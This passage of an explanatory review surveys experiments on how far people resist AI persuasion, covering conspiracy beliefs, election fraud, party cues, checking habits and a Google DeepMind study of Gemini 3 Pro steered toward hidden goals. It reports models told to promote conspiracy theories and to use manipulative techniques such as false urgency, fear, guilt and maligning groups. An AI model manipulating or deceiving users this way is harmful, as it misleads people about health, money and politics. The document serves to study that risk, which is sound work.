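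Even in the United States, conversation evidently had some effect despite party loyalty. Lin and colleagues put the shift among likely Trump voters at roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier presidential elections.

### Conspiracy theories and election fraud

Arguments can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, although many psychologists expected these beliefs to resist facts because believers seemed to hold them for emotional or social reasons. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. An AI model then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. It also appeared among people who said the theory was important to their view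 of themselves. The average effect across nine trials of such dialogues was later estimated at 0.45 standard deviations.

Later experiments tested conspiracy theories more closely tied to identity. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports a trial with 1,224 people who endorsed at least one such theory. Some discussed the theory with an AI model that tried to debunk it, some discussed working from home, and some only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversations reduced belief substantially compared with the other two conditions, and made participants who had disliked Jews view them more favourably.

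Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied a clearly partisan belief among 1,802 Republicans who thought that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. AI models fact-checked each person's own claims, using either information or arguments that appealed to the person's values. Both approaches reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. If identity were the main obstacle, the arguments that appealed to values should have worked better than information, but the two approaches did not differ significantly.

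The strongest deniers moved the most, although one would expect them to move the least if the people most invested in the belief defended it hardest. This may be partly because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has further to fall than someone who starts at 55, and because extreme answers tend to drift back towards the average when researchers ask again. Still, the result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that facts can't sway strong deniers.

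All these dialogues pushed people towards the truth. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects was small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

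Two results depended on the model more than on the audience. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points when arguing for them but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them. When they asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points in the same experiment, so testing only GPT-5.2 could have wrongly suggested that people are very hard to talk into conspiracy theories.

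To see who was easiest to persuade, Costello and colleagues also estimated how far belief differed, within each kind of person, between hearing the model argue for a theory and hearing it argue against. This gap was wider among people who trusted AI and narrower among those who used it often. Party, conservatism and religiosity were not reliably associated with it. The gap depended more on the theory itself, at 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base that features in stories about aliens.

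The study is a weaker test of identity's effect than its numbers suggest. Because participants chose theories they were unsure about, it excluded anyone whose loyalties had already made them certain. The analysis also tested whether conservatives were easier or harder to persuade in general, whereas Kahan predicts that both conservatives and liberals will resist conclusions that hurt their own side.

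The consequences of holding a belief did seem to matter once other people could see it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguing against the theory reduced the share who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant, even though both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points. People may have been willing to consider a theory that they didn't want to endorse publicly.

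### What identity adds once priors are equal

The randomised experiments suggest that identity has some effect of its own. Belonging to an invented team changed which statements people accepted, and labelling an attitude as moral made it harder to shift, though neither could have changed what people knew. But the effect is probably much smaller than raw comparisons imply. The fourfold gap between political and non-political beliefs among the 40 liberals includes the effect of years of practice in arguing about politics. Johnson and Eagly's average of 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations for values probably includes some of that effect too, so it is more plausible as an upper limit than as an estimate. When people were given a real argument, opposition from their own leader did not noticeably reduce its effect.

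Identity influences what people initially believe, which sources they trust and what they choose to read. It may protect beliefs more in these ways than by changing how people respond to an argument. In their review *Resistance to Persuasion*, Albarracín and Karan (2022) report that people moderately prefer information that agrees with them, and that avoiding opposing information is a highly successful way to resist persuasion. They also describe an experiment on abortion and euthanasia in which people who felt confident they could defend their views were more willing to read opposing articles, and more likely to change their minds as a result.

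Experiments show every participant the message, whereas in daily life people can ignore a partisan website or a canvasser from the other party. Experiments may therefore underestimate how well identity protects beliefs from such sources. Their results may be a better guide to the influence of a chatbot that people already use for recipes and tax questions, since few of those users chose it for its politics.

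## What difference do trusted alternative sources make?

Someone who hears a surprising claim about a drug from a chatbot may already have heard the opposite from a doctor, or may ask one next week. Either conversation limits how far the chatbot can mislead them, but a typical experiment can detect only the effect of the earlier one.

Other sources can protect a belief in four ways:

- *Pretreatment*: the person has already heard the arguments, so the message adds little.
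- *Competition*: a rival message reaches the person too and offsets the persuader's.
- *A trusted cue*: the person knows where their party or their doctor stands and goes along with it.
- *Checking*: the person later asks an expert, looks the claim up or compares it with their own experience.

The updating formula from the discussion of knowledge shows why timing matters. Suppose someone thinks a drug helps 30 patients in 100, with a prior SD of 10. A chatbot says it helps 70, and a doctor says 30. They trust the doctor more, so the message SD is 20 for the chatbot and 5 for the doctor.

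| Order | Belief after the first source | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, then doctor | 38 | 31.9 |
| Doctor, then chatbot | 30 | 31.9 |

Both people end up with the same belief. But researchers who measured belief just before and just after the chatbot spoke would record a shift of 8 points in the first case and 1.9 in the second. They would conclude that the first person was easy to persuade, although the doctor protects both people equally well. If the other source were a friend they trusted no more than the chatbot, their belief would end at 36.7.

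### Arguments people have met before

In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012), James Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined pretreatment, which is exposure to arguments before an experiment tests them. They controlled this exposure in one study, while in another it came from the news. In both, it could change what the experiment found. Opinions can therefore look fixed in an experiment because the same arguments have already moved them.

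In the earlier example, a reader sees three messages with the same conclusion. An experiment that delivered only the last message would measure an effect of 3.3 points, although the three together had moved the reader by 30. For this reason, heavily publicised topics can look the most resistant even if publicity has shaped opinion on them more than on any others.

Pretreatment is also weak protection against manipulation. It reduces the effect of arguments people already know, but a manipulator can invent a claim nobody has heard. For example, a chatbot could make up a vaccine batch recall, which would be new even to someone who has heard every standard argument about the vaccine.

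Rival messages can counter new claims, provided that someone answers those claims. Druckman notes that classic persuasion experiments have a single speaker, while much of politics has several competing for the same audience. Dennis Chong and Druckman argued that this competition makes people think harder and choose the argument that seems stronger, so opposing arguments don't simply cancel out. In one of their examples, a hate group wants to hold a rally. A credible source's warning about public safety swayed people who also heard a less credible source defend free speech.

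So competition helps whichever side seems stronger, and that side need not be right. Timing also matters. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman found that when opposing messages arrived weeks apart, many people gave more weight to the latest one. The formula above gives the same result in either order. If people do favour what they heard last, a doctor's appointment after a chatbot conversation would undo more of the damage than the formula implies, and a chatbot consulted after the appointment would do more damage.

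### Elections with and without party labels

Election campaigns offer a lot of evidence on whether a trusted cue blocks persuasion, because only some ballots have party labels. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 American field experiments on campaign mail, calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine of their own. The table shows their averages for the existing studies, in percentage points of support.

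| Type of contest | Estimates | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 29 | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 11 | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | 4 | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 7 | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 23 | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

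An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. The nine new experiments also averaged about zero. Ballot measures are clearly different, though 12 of the 23 estimates come from one study of mail, and none of those 12 reaches 3 points. Kalla and Broockman treat the effect in primaries as clear too, but its interval includes zero. The two most precise primary estimates are 0.4 and 1.4 points. The average is much higher because of a few small experiments, including one that found a 42-point effect from a candidate's visit.

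Kalla and Broockman argue that the party label explains why persuasion fails in general elections but can work in primaries and ballot measures. In a general election, most voters already agree with their party on the issues they care about, so they can follow the label and make the choice they would have made after studying the candidates. Voters don't have this shortcut in a primary or a ballot measure. Most of the primaries and ballot measures were closely fought, so competition can't by itself explain why persuasion fails in general elections.

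One of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of party labels. At the end of conversations about other races in North Carolina in 2016, canvassers handed voters leaflets about the contest for governor, which had party labels, and a state Supreme Court contest, which did not. The leaflets raised support by 0.18 standard deviations in the court race and 0.07 in the governor's race. The canvassers, voters and date were the same for both. But the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, and voters presumably also knew much less about the judges than about the governor.

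Other results suggest that a party label alone doesn't block persuasion. Doherty and Adler studied mailers for state legislative candidates who had party labels throughout. Mailers that arrived months before the election still raised support by 3 points when measured immediately. The effect had disappeared in a later survey, and the same mailers had no clear effect when they arrived close to election day. Kalla and Broockman saw a similar pattern in the 2016 Senate race in Ohio, where canvassing in late August initially raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points, but the effect was gone by election day. Forgetting could explain why the early effects faded, but not why canvassing close to the election failed from the start.

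By then, voters had heard more from the media and both campaigns, so there was more pretreatment and competition. General elections usually have more of both than ballot measures do. Ballot measures also concern policies rather than people, and Druckman notes that attitudes towards individuals are harder to change. The missing label therefore probably explains some of the 3-point gap between ballot measures and general elections, but these data can't show how much. The early effects suggest that the label works mainly in combination with a campaign, by giving voters a position to return to once they have heard from both sides.

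The influence of party cues also depends on the topic. In a study of 34 policy questions described by Druckman, learning a party's position shifted opinion by 15% of the scale on whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, but by only 1% on whether police should wear body cameras. Most people can form a view of body cameras without help. Even when a cue moves their opinion, people may still respond to arguments, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found when party leaders took the opposite side.

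### Doctors, vaccines and personal experience

Doctors can guide people's views on health as parties do in politics, but only if people know what doctors think. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 doctors in the Czech Republic and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. In a representative sample of 2,101 Czech adults, nine in ten underestimated this figure, and the most common guess was 50%. The researchers then told a random subset of these adults the true figure. Vaccination in this group was about 4 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and the difference lasted throughout the nine-month study.

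A single fact rarely has such a lasting effect on behaviour. The effect probably lasted because the fact corrected a mistake about a source people already trusted, and because later contact with doctors would tend to confirm it. But the experiment also shows that doctors offer less protection when people misjudge what the profession believes. Media debates had apparently left many people thinking the profession was divided, so they could not be guided by its real view. A manipulator could exploit the same trust by lying about what most doctors believe.

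Researchers have tested vaccine chatbots against advice from a recognised health source. In a French experiment by Sacha Altay and colleagues, a few minutes with a chatbot that answered common questions made people more favourable to COVID-19 vaccines than reading a short paragraph did. In a harder test, Neil Sehgal and colleagues (2025) assigned 930 vaccine-hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of two AI chatbots, official public-health material or no message, and asked whether they intended to have their children vaccinated against HPV.

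Compared with no message, the chatbots raised intentions by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. None did better than the official material, and the one that gave short, conversational replies did significantly worse. The chatbots' effects had faded after 15 days, while the effect of the official material was still detectable after 45.

The chatbots changed these parents' intentions by a fair amount, but comparing them only with official material would have made the parents look resistant to chatbots. The chatbot and the health authority also agreed with each other, so the result can't show how well official material would protect parents against a chatbot that argued the other way.

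People can also check some claims against their own experience. In 1978, Harold Zucker compared news coverage with polls about which problems Americans considered most important. Public concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, which most people knew mainly from the news, tended to rise after coverage increased. Concern about the cost of living, unemployment and crime, which people experience directly, did not follow this pattern. Zucker measured how much people worried about an issue, not which side they took, and polls can't establish cause as firmly as an experiment. Still, shoppers who see prices every week are plausibly hard to mislead about them.

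This protection depends more on the topic than on the domain. In health, people can tell within hours whether a remedy has relieved a headache, but they can't tell whether a supplement has prevented a cancer they might never have had. In finance, they will discover that a claim about their bank's fees was wrong when they read their next statement, but they may not discover a wrong claim about pension returns for 30 years.

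### Who checks what a chatbot says?

Access to a doctor or a search engine protects only the people who use it. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave false health advice to 477 American adults. News outlets reported on it in September 2026. Participants thought they were testing a new health assistant, but its answers were scripted and included false claims. One was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

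In Liao and Sundar's study, the assistant was either plain or chatty, with greetings and references to earlier remarks. Participants also had one of four kinds of access to a fact-check: none, a visual cue only, a check they had to click on before continuing, or a check they could skip. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was chatty. The chatty style made the assistant seem less mechanical, but did not make people think it was more accurate.

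Of the 122 participants who could choose whether to check, 61 did so, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. Those who clicked found the information less credible and trusted the assistant less, but the cue alone made almost no difference. The compulsory check is important because people who choose to check may have been more doubtful from the start.

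Half is probably more than one should expect outside the laboratory, because the check in the laboratory was one click away on the same screen. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 (19%) had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, while 30 had followed its advice. With so few users, the true share who checked could be from about 11% to 30%. People checked information from search engines and health websites more often. When they did check something they had found online, they most often asked a health professional.

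The share of people who check a claim matters as much as how well checking works. Suppose a false claim raises belief by 20 points, and checking it removes 15 of them. The average effect is 12.5 points if half of people check, and 17 if a fifth do. Checking protects people even less if those who check are mostly those who would have doubted the claim anyway.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot whose answers were wrong half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants checked every answer, while others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Participants were also more likely to agree with wrong answers when the chatbot had a warm style.

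The questions were trivia, such as which country has the most forest per person, and participants earned 10 pence for each one. People might take more care when choosing a medicine. But if checking is largely a personal habit, many people will still be unprotected, even in a domain with excellent experts.

Looking something up does not always make people more accurate. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting a second AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but using web search was not. The second system may not have caused the improvement. They also describe research in which searching online about false news made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. In another experiment they cite, web search made people less likely to agree blindly with an AI model on medical questions and improved their accuracy, but people with access to the model still did worse overall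 than people without it.

### When AI is the trusted source

Many people now use AI as one of the sources they check others against, but trust in it varies by subject. In a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 29% of adults said they trusted chatbots for reliable health information, and 19% said the same about politics. About half trusted them on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance. These figures are old for such a fast-changing technology, and both trust and use may have grown since.

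Even if people trust a chatbot more about health than about politics, it may not be more persuasive about health, because they may have someone better to ask. In the example at the start, the final belief depended on how much the person trusted the chatbot compared with the doctor, so a survey of trust in AI alone can't predict which domain will resist it. Researchers would also need to ask about the alternatives and how easily people can reach them, since a trusted doctor with a three-week waiting list is little help with a question someone wants answered tonight.

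*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI chatbot rather than another participant. They discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. For both groups, an AI model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view.

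Tomaino's explanation is that people see an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Because they argue less, they also rehearse fewer of their own reasons, which could weaken the protection that knowledge gives against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers may therefore have left out one of AI's advantages, since participants did not know whether their partner was human.

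Few people have strong feelings about when to exercise, and even fewer have an authority they trust on it. Someone discussing abortion or their own cancer treatment may argue with a chatbot as hard as they would with a person. If so, the AI label would widen the differences between topics by making people more passive on the subjects they care least about.

### What an immediate measurement misses

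Most persuasion experiments present a message and ask for opinions a few minutes later, before participants can hear from a doctor, spouse or rival campaign. Their results therefore reflect some kinds of resistance to persuasion but leave out the resistance that comes from hearing other sources.

| Source of protection | When it acts | Does an immediate measurement include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretreatment | Before the message | Yes, as a smaller shift |
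| Competition | Before, during or after | Only if people have met the rival message |
| Trusted cue | Once people know it | Only if they know it already or the study supplies it |
| Checking | Usually after the message | No, unless the study allows time and access |

A persuasion experiment could shift beliefs equally on two topics, but those beliefs could be very different a month later. If everyone discusses one topic with a doctor and nobody discusses the other, the experiment will miss the main difference between the topics.

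*Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* compares what participants in experiments learned about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, with what the public learned from real news coverage. Among the public, only people whose preferred news source had reported the facts, or who had been unsure of them beforehand, learned as much as participants in the experiments. Experiments that expose every participant to a message can therefore exaggerate its effect on the public as a whole.

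Following people for longer would help, but a follow-up survey alone can't show why an effect faded. People may have checked the claim, heard a rival message or forgotten the conversation. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the rise in conspiracy belief that an AI model had caused. But the researchers supplied those corrections, so the finding doesn't show whether people would have looked for them on their own.

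A better experiment would let people use outside sources and randomly vary how easy this is. Researchers could give everyone the same misleading advice, offer a random half a free call with a doctor or financial adviser during the following week, and then measure everyone's beliefs and decisions. The difference between the groups would show how much the offer protects people on average, counting those who never take it up. Running the same test in several domains would show whether experts protect people better in some than in others. The researchers would have to correct the advice at the end, and could not ethically use claims that might lead someone to harm themselves before then.

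For some decisions, however, the effect measured immediately is the one that matters. A person who transfers their savings during a conversation can't undo the loss by asking their bank about it the following week. False urgency works by getting people to act before they consult anyone, so a manipulator can succeed with it even in a domain where good advice is easy to find.

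## Why did AI manipulation look weakest on health and strongest on finance?

The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same basic procedure for public policy, finance and health, so it compares domains more directly than any of the experiments described so far. It found that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, was most effective on finance and least effective on health. However, the underlying counts show that much of the difference came from the comparison groups. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, it moved about as many of them towards its side on health as on finance.

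### Three tasks and a one-sided baseline

The study recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India through online work platforms. It consisted of nine experiments, one for each domain in each country. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, gave their opinion again, and then had two chances to act on it.

- *Public policy.* Participants considered one of three policies from their own country, such as ending federal funding for public broadcasters in the United States or setting a single national minimum wage in India. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group.
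- *Finance.* Participants split an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to consult a financial adviser, and stake a small extra bonus on their chosen split. In Britain and the United States, the bonus could double, stay the same or halve.
- *Health.* Participants chose a problem (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and said which of two supplements they preferred. One was more effective but had a higher risk of side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

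The baseline group read six cards that all favoured the same option. The policy cards gave six arguments, supposedly from top Google search results. The finance cards gave analysts' reasons, three for buying one fund and three for avoiding the other. The health cards gave reviews supposedly from a focus group, with three good reviews of one supplement and three bad reviews of the other.

The other two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. Under *explicit steering*, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques. Under *non-explicit steering*, they gave it the goal but no techniques, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

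The results therefore show how much more persuasive the AI was than a set of one-sided cards, but not how much either one influenced people compared with no message.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. If someone initially leaned against the promoted option, the belief *flipped* when they crossed the middle of the scale. If someone was neutral or already leaned towards the option, the belief *strengthened* when they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80. Either change could come from good arguments as well as manipulation. For example, a participant whom the AI persuaded to favor the stable fund may have received sensible advice.

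### The counts behind the odds ratios

The percentages below come from the study's published counts. The odds ratios compare explicit steering with the cards.

| Outcome | Domain | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Belief strengthened | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
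| Belief strengthened | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Belief flipped | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Belief flipped | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Belief flipped | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

The AI strengthened the beliefs of more people on health (59%) than on finance (49%), but the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was more than four times as high on finance. This is because the odds ratio compares the AI with the cards, which strengthened beliefs for 58% of people on health and only 17% on finance. With the finance cards as the baseline, the odds ratio for health would have been 7.0 instead of 1.04.

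Under explicit steering, the share of people whose belief either strengthened or flipped was 57% on health, 56% on finance and 53% on policy. With the cards, it was 52% on health, 25% on finance and 40% on policy. So the AI's results were similar in all three domains, while the cards' share was about twice as high on health as on finance.

Finance's lead over health shrinks but doesn't disappear when we count only flipped beliefs. The AI beat the cards by 30 percentage points on finance and by 9 on health. About half of that 21-point gap comes from the cards doing better on health, and the other half from the AI flipping more beliefs on finance (65%, against 55% on health). The AI's higher flip rate on finance is the study's best evidence that people were easier to manipulate there, since a manipulator mostly needs to win over people who start out opposed.

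Even this comparison is imperfect. Under the study's definitions, a health participant who ended at exactly 50 had flipped, but a policy participant had to go past 50. The scales also meant different things. Moving from 60 to 80 on a policy means feeling surer about it, while moving from 60% to 80% in one fund means giving up some of the safety of diversification. Many people may have wanted to keep a mixture, which could explain why the finance cards strengthened so few beliefs.

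The baseline on health may have been high because the reviews were unusually persuasive, or because people held their views on the supplements so loosely that almost anything would have changed them. If the second explanation is right, health was the least resistant of the three domains, and the AI looked weak because the cards had already persuaded most of the people it could have persuaded. A group that received no message would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

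### From beliefs to actions

The effects on behaviour were much smaller. This table compares explicit steering with the cards.

| Action | Domain | Cards | Explicit steering | Difference | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | Policy | 34% | 40% | 6.7 points | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Consult an adviser | Finance | 17% | 20% | 2.7 points | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
| Consult an adviser | Health | 20% | 21% | 1.1 points | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
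| Donate | Policy | 12% | 15% | 2.6 points | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Stake the bonus | Finance | 52% | 62% | 10.3 points | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Pay for a trial | Health | 10% | 11% | 1.3 points | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

Health again comes last, but measured in odds ratios, the differences between domains are small enough to be due to chance. On spending money, for example, the odds ratio was 1.52 for finance and 1.16 for health, with widely overlapping intervals. In percentage points, finance clearly leads health on the same measure (10.3 against 1.3). But donating money isn't equivalent to staking a bonus on a fund, which might pay off. Half of the finance participants staked their bonus after reading the cards.

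The actions also differed in how closely they tracked the AI's goal. The paper counts a petition or donation only if it supported the side that the AI or the cards had promoted. The finance and health actions were based on the participant's own final choice, so someone who rejected the AI's advice and staked the bonus on a different split would still have counted as a success for the AI.

Asking to consult an adviser is especially weak evidence that manipulation succeeded. The person might have been ready to follow the AI's suggestion, or they might have been wary and wanted a second opinion. A manipulator would also presumably prefer that its targets not speak to a professional.

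The next table ranks the domains under explicit steering from the largest result to the smallest.

| Measure | Improvement over the cards | Share after talking to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Finance, policy, health | Health, policy, finance |
| Belief flipped | Finance, policy, health | Finance, health, policy |
| Petition or adviser | Policy, finance, health | Policy, health, finance |
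| Money | Finance, policy, health | Finance, policy, health |

The rankings in the middle column are the same in percentage points, odds ratios and persuasion rates, and also for non-explicit steering. So the AI's improvement over the cards was reliably smallest on health, at least in this sample. But health is last on only one of the four measures in the right-hand column, so the finding that AI manipulation was weakest on health depends on the comparison with the cards.

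### A strong baseline, a dull conversation or a cautious model

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger health baseline could explain part of the difference. They suggest that people may have found focus-group reviews more appealing than analysts' opinions or summaries of search results. That is plausible, since a review such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" is vivid and seems to come from someone who has tried the product. But they describe the baseline as uniquely effective on health, which fits the results for flipped beliefs better than those for strengthened beliefs. For strengthened beliefs, finance had the more unusual baseline, at 17%, compared with 47% for policy and 58% for health.

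They also suggest that the health conversations were duller. Participants rated the AI afterwards from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Each cell gives the average rating under non-explicit steering, then under explicit steering.

| Quality | Health | Finance | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 2.78, 3.32 | 4.06, 4.21 | 4.32, 4.36 |
| Helpful | 2.71, 3.16 | 3.90, 4.06 | 4.25, 4.24 |
| Engaging | 3.20, 3.42 | 3.99, 4.06 | 4.22, 4.24 |
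| Repetitive | 4.25, 3.98 | 3.90, 3.85 | 3.22, 3.27 |

Participants thought less of the AI on health, rating it more than a point less knowledgeable than on policy. Within health, the AI seemed more knowledgeable under explicit steering and flipped more beliefs (55% against 41%). Both patterns fit the idea that a dull conversation made the AI less persuasive.

Across domains, however, the ratings predict the results poorly. The AI had its best ratings on policy, but its advantage over the cards was larger on finance, where people found it almost as repetitive as on health. The ratings could also be a result of persuasion rather than a cause, because people who reject an AI's advice may then rate it as unhelpful.

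The third explanation is that Google trains Gemini to be careful about medical advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may have made the model stick more closely to the information in its instructions, and so become less engaging. They did not test this by weakening these safeguards or by comparing the model's caution across domains.

Safeguards could reduce an AI model's influence by making it refuse to argue for a supplement, add warnings that undermine its own case, or keep repeating the few claims it had. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 usually wouldn't promote conspiracy theories, but GPT-4o promoted them about equally well with and without its usual safeguards. So we can't assume that safeguards explain a weak result just because a model has them.

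The health conversations may have been repetitive for the simpler reason that the AI had little to say. The researchers had invented the supplements and described each in a few lines, so a model that didn't make things up would soon have run out of facts. The funds were invented too, but the AI could discuss technology shares, inflation and the benefits of spreading risk. The policies were real, so it could draw on years of public debate. In the experiments that compared AI with human debaters, AI's advantage seemed to come from the number of claims it made. A shortage of material could therefore have made the AI less persuasive on health even without safeguards.

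This would also help explain why explicit steering mattered more on health. The paper mentions the instruction not to invent misinformation only for the non-explicit condition. A model without that restriction could invent benefits and side effects, and might sound more knowledgeable as a result. The comparison can't show whether any extra persuasion came from invented facts, emotional pressure or both.

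The stronger baseline is probably the main explanation. Under explicit steering, the share of people whose belief strengthened or flipped was about the same on health as on finance, so neither dullness nor safeguards clearly reduced the AI's influence. Under non-explicit steering, that share was 46% on health and 51% in the other two domains, so dullness or caution may have had a modest effect. The effect could be larger if people held their views on the supplements less firmly than their views in the other domains, because the AI should then have moved more of them.

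A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to test it with its safeguards on, since that is how users will encounter it. But in a study of whether people resist persuasion on health, the safeguards are a confounding factor. A different model, or the same model with its safeguards bypassed, could be much more persuasive to the same audience. Researchers could separate the effect of safeguards from the audience's resistance by counting refusals, warnings and new claims in the transcripts for each domain, and by repeating the experiment with a version that lacks health safeguards.

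### More manipulation, similar results

The study also measured the model's *propensity* to manipulate, meaning how often it used manipulative techniques, and compared this with its *efficacy*, meaning how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- unfairly blaming or maligning a group
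- making people doubt the people and institutions around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini 3 Pro used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its messages when it was told to manipulate people (explicit steering) and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal (non-explicit steering).

Explicit steering made little difference to the results on policy. It strengthened the beliefs of 56% of people, compared with 55% under non-explicit steering, and flipped the beliefs of 49%, compared with 46%. The share who signed a petition was 40%, compared with 39%, and about 15% donated in both groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

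People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or encouraged doubt about other people and institutions. None of the techniques was significantly associated with behaviour. The model may have used fear and guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, so these associations don't show that such appeals backfire.

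Labelling errors could also weaken or hide a correlation between a particular technique and persuasion. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of harder cases it matched lay raters' labels only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with the judge on some of these cases at a rate only slightly better than chance. Labelling errors are a less convincing explanation for the similar results of the two steering conditions, because that comparison doesn't depend on labelling each message correctly.

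Other evidence is consistent with this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller study with 610 participants in Britain. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective at changing beliefs or behaviour. A study of that size could easily have missed a small increase in effectiveness.

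So propensity is a poor substitute for efficacy. A company that only counted manipulative messages would have greatly overestimated the danger of explicit steering on policy. But Akbulut and colleagues consider attempts to manipulate people harmful even when they fail, and measuring only changed minds would have missed a threefold increase in those attempts.

This conclusion applies mainly to policy. On health, explicit steering changed significantly more beliefs than non-explicit steering, and on finance it strengthened more beliefs. The researchers did not count manipulative techniques in these two domains because they had validated the AI judge only on policy conversations. We therefore don't know whether the model manipulated people more on finance than on health. If it did, that might explain part of the difference between the two domains.

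When another AI simulated the participant, manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5% of messages under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with humans. Simulations can show that a model is capable of manipulation, but they may overstate how often people would encounter it.

### Differences between countries

Results also varied by country on every measure in every domain. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas Britain and the United States differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions offered on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

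These comparisons combined the card groups with the AI groups, so they show that people in some countries were more likely to change their beliefs or take action, but not that AI was more persuasive there. For example, people in one country might be more willing to sign petitions in general, which would raise the figures in both groups.

The topics also varied by country. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, the minimum wage and the employment status of gig workers, none of which appeared in the British or American experiments. The Indian funds also had different names and expected returns. Comparing the three countries can therefore show that results from one place may not hold in another, but not how much culture contributed to the differences.

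### What invented products and a closed browser leave out

Earlier sections considered how people's knowledge, identity, and access to sources they trust might make some beliefs resistant to persuasion. This study provides little evidence about these factors because its design removed most of their influence in finance and health.

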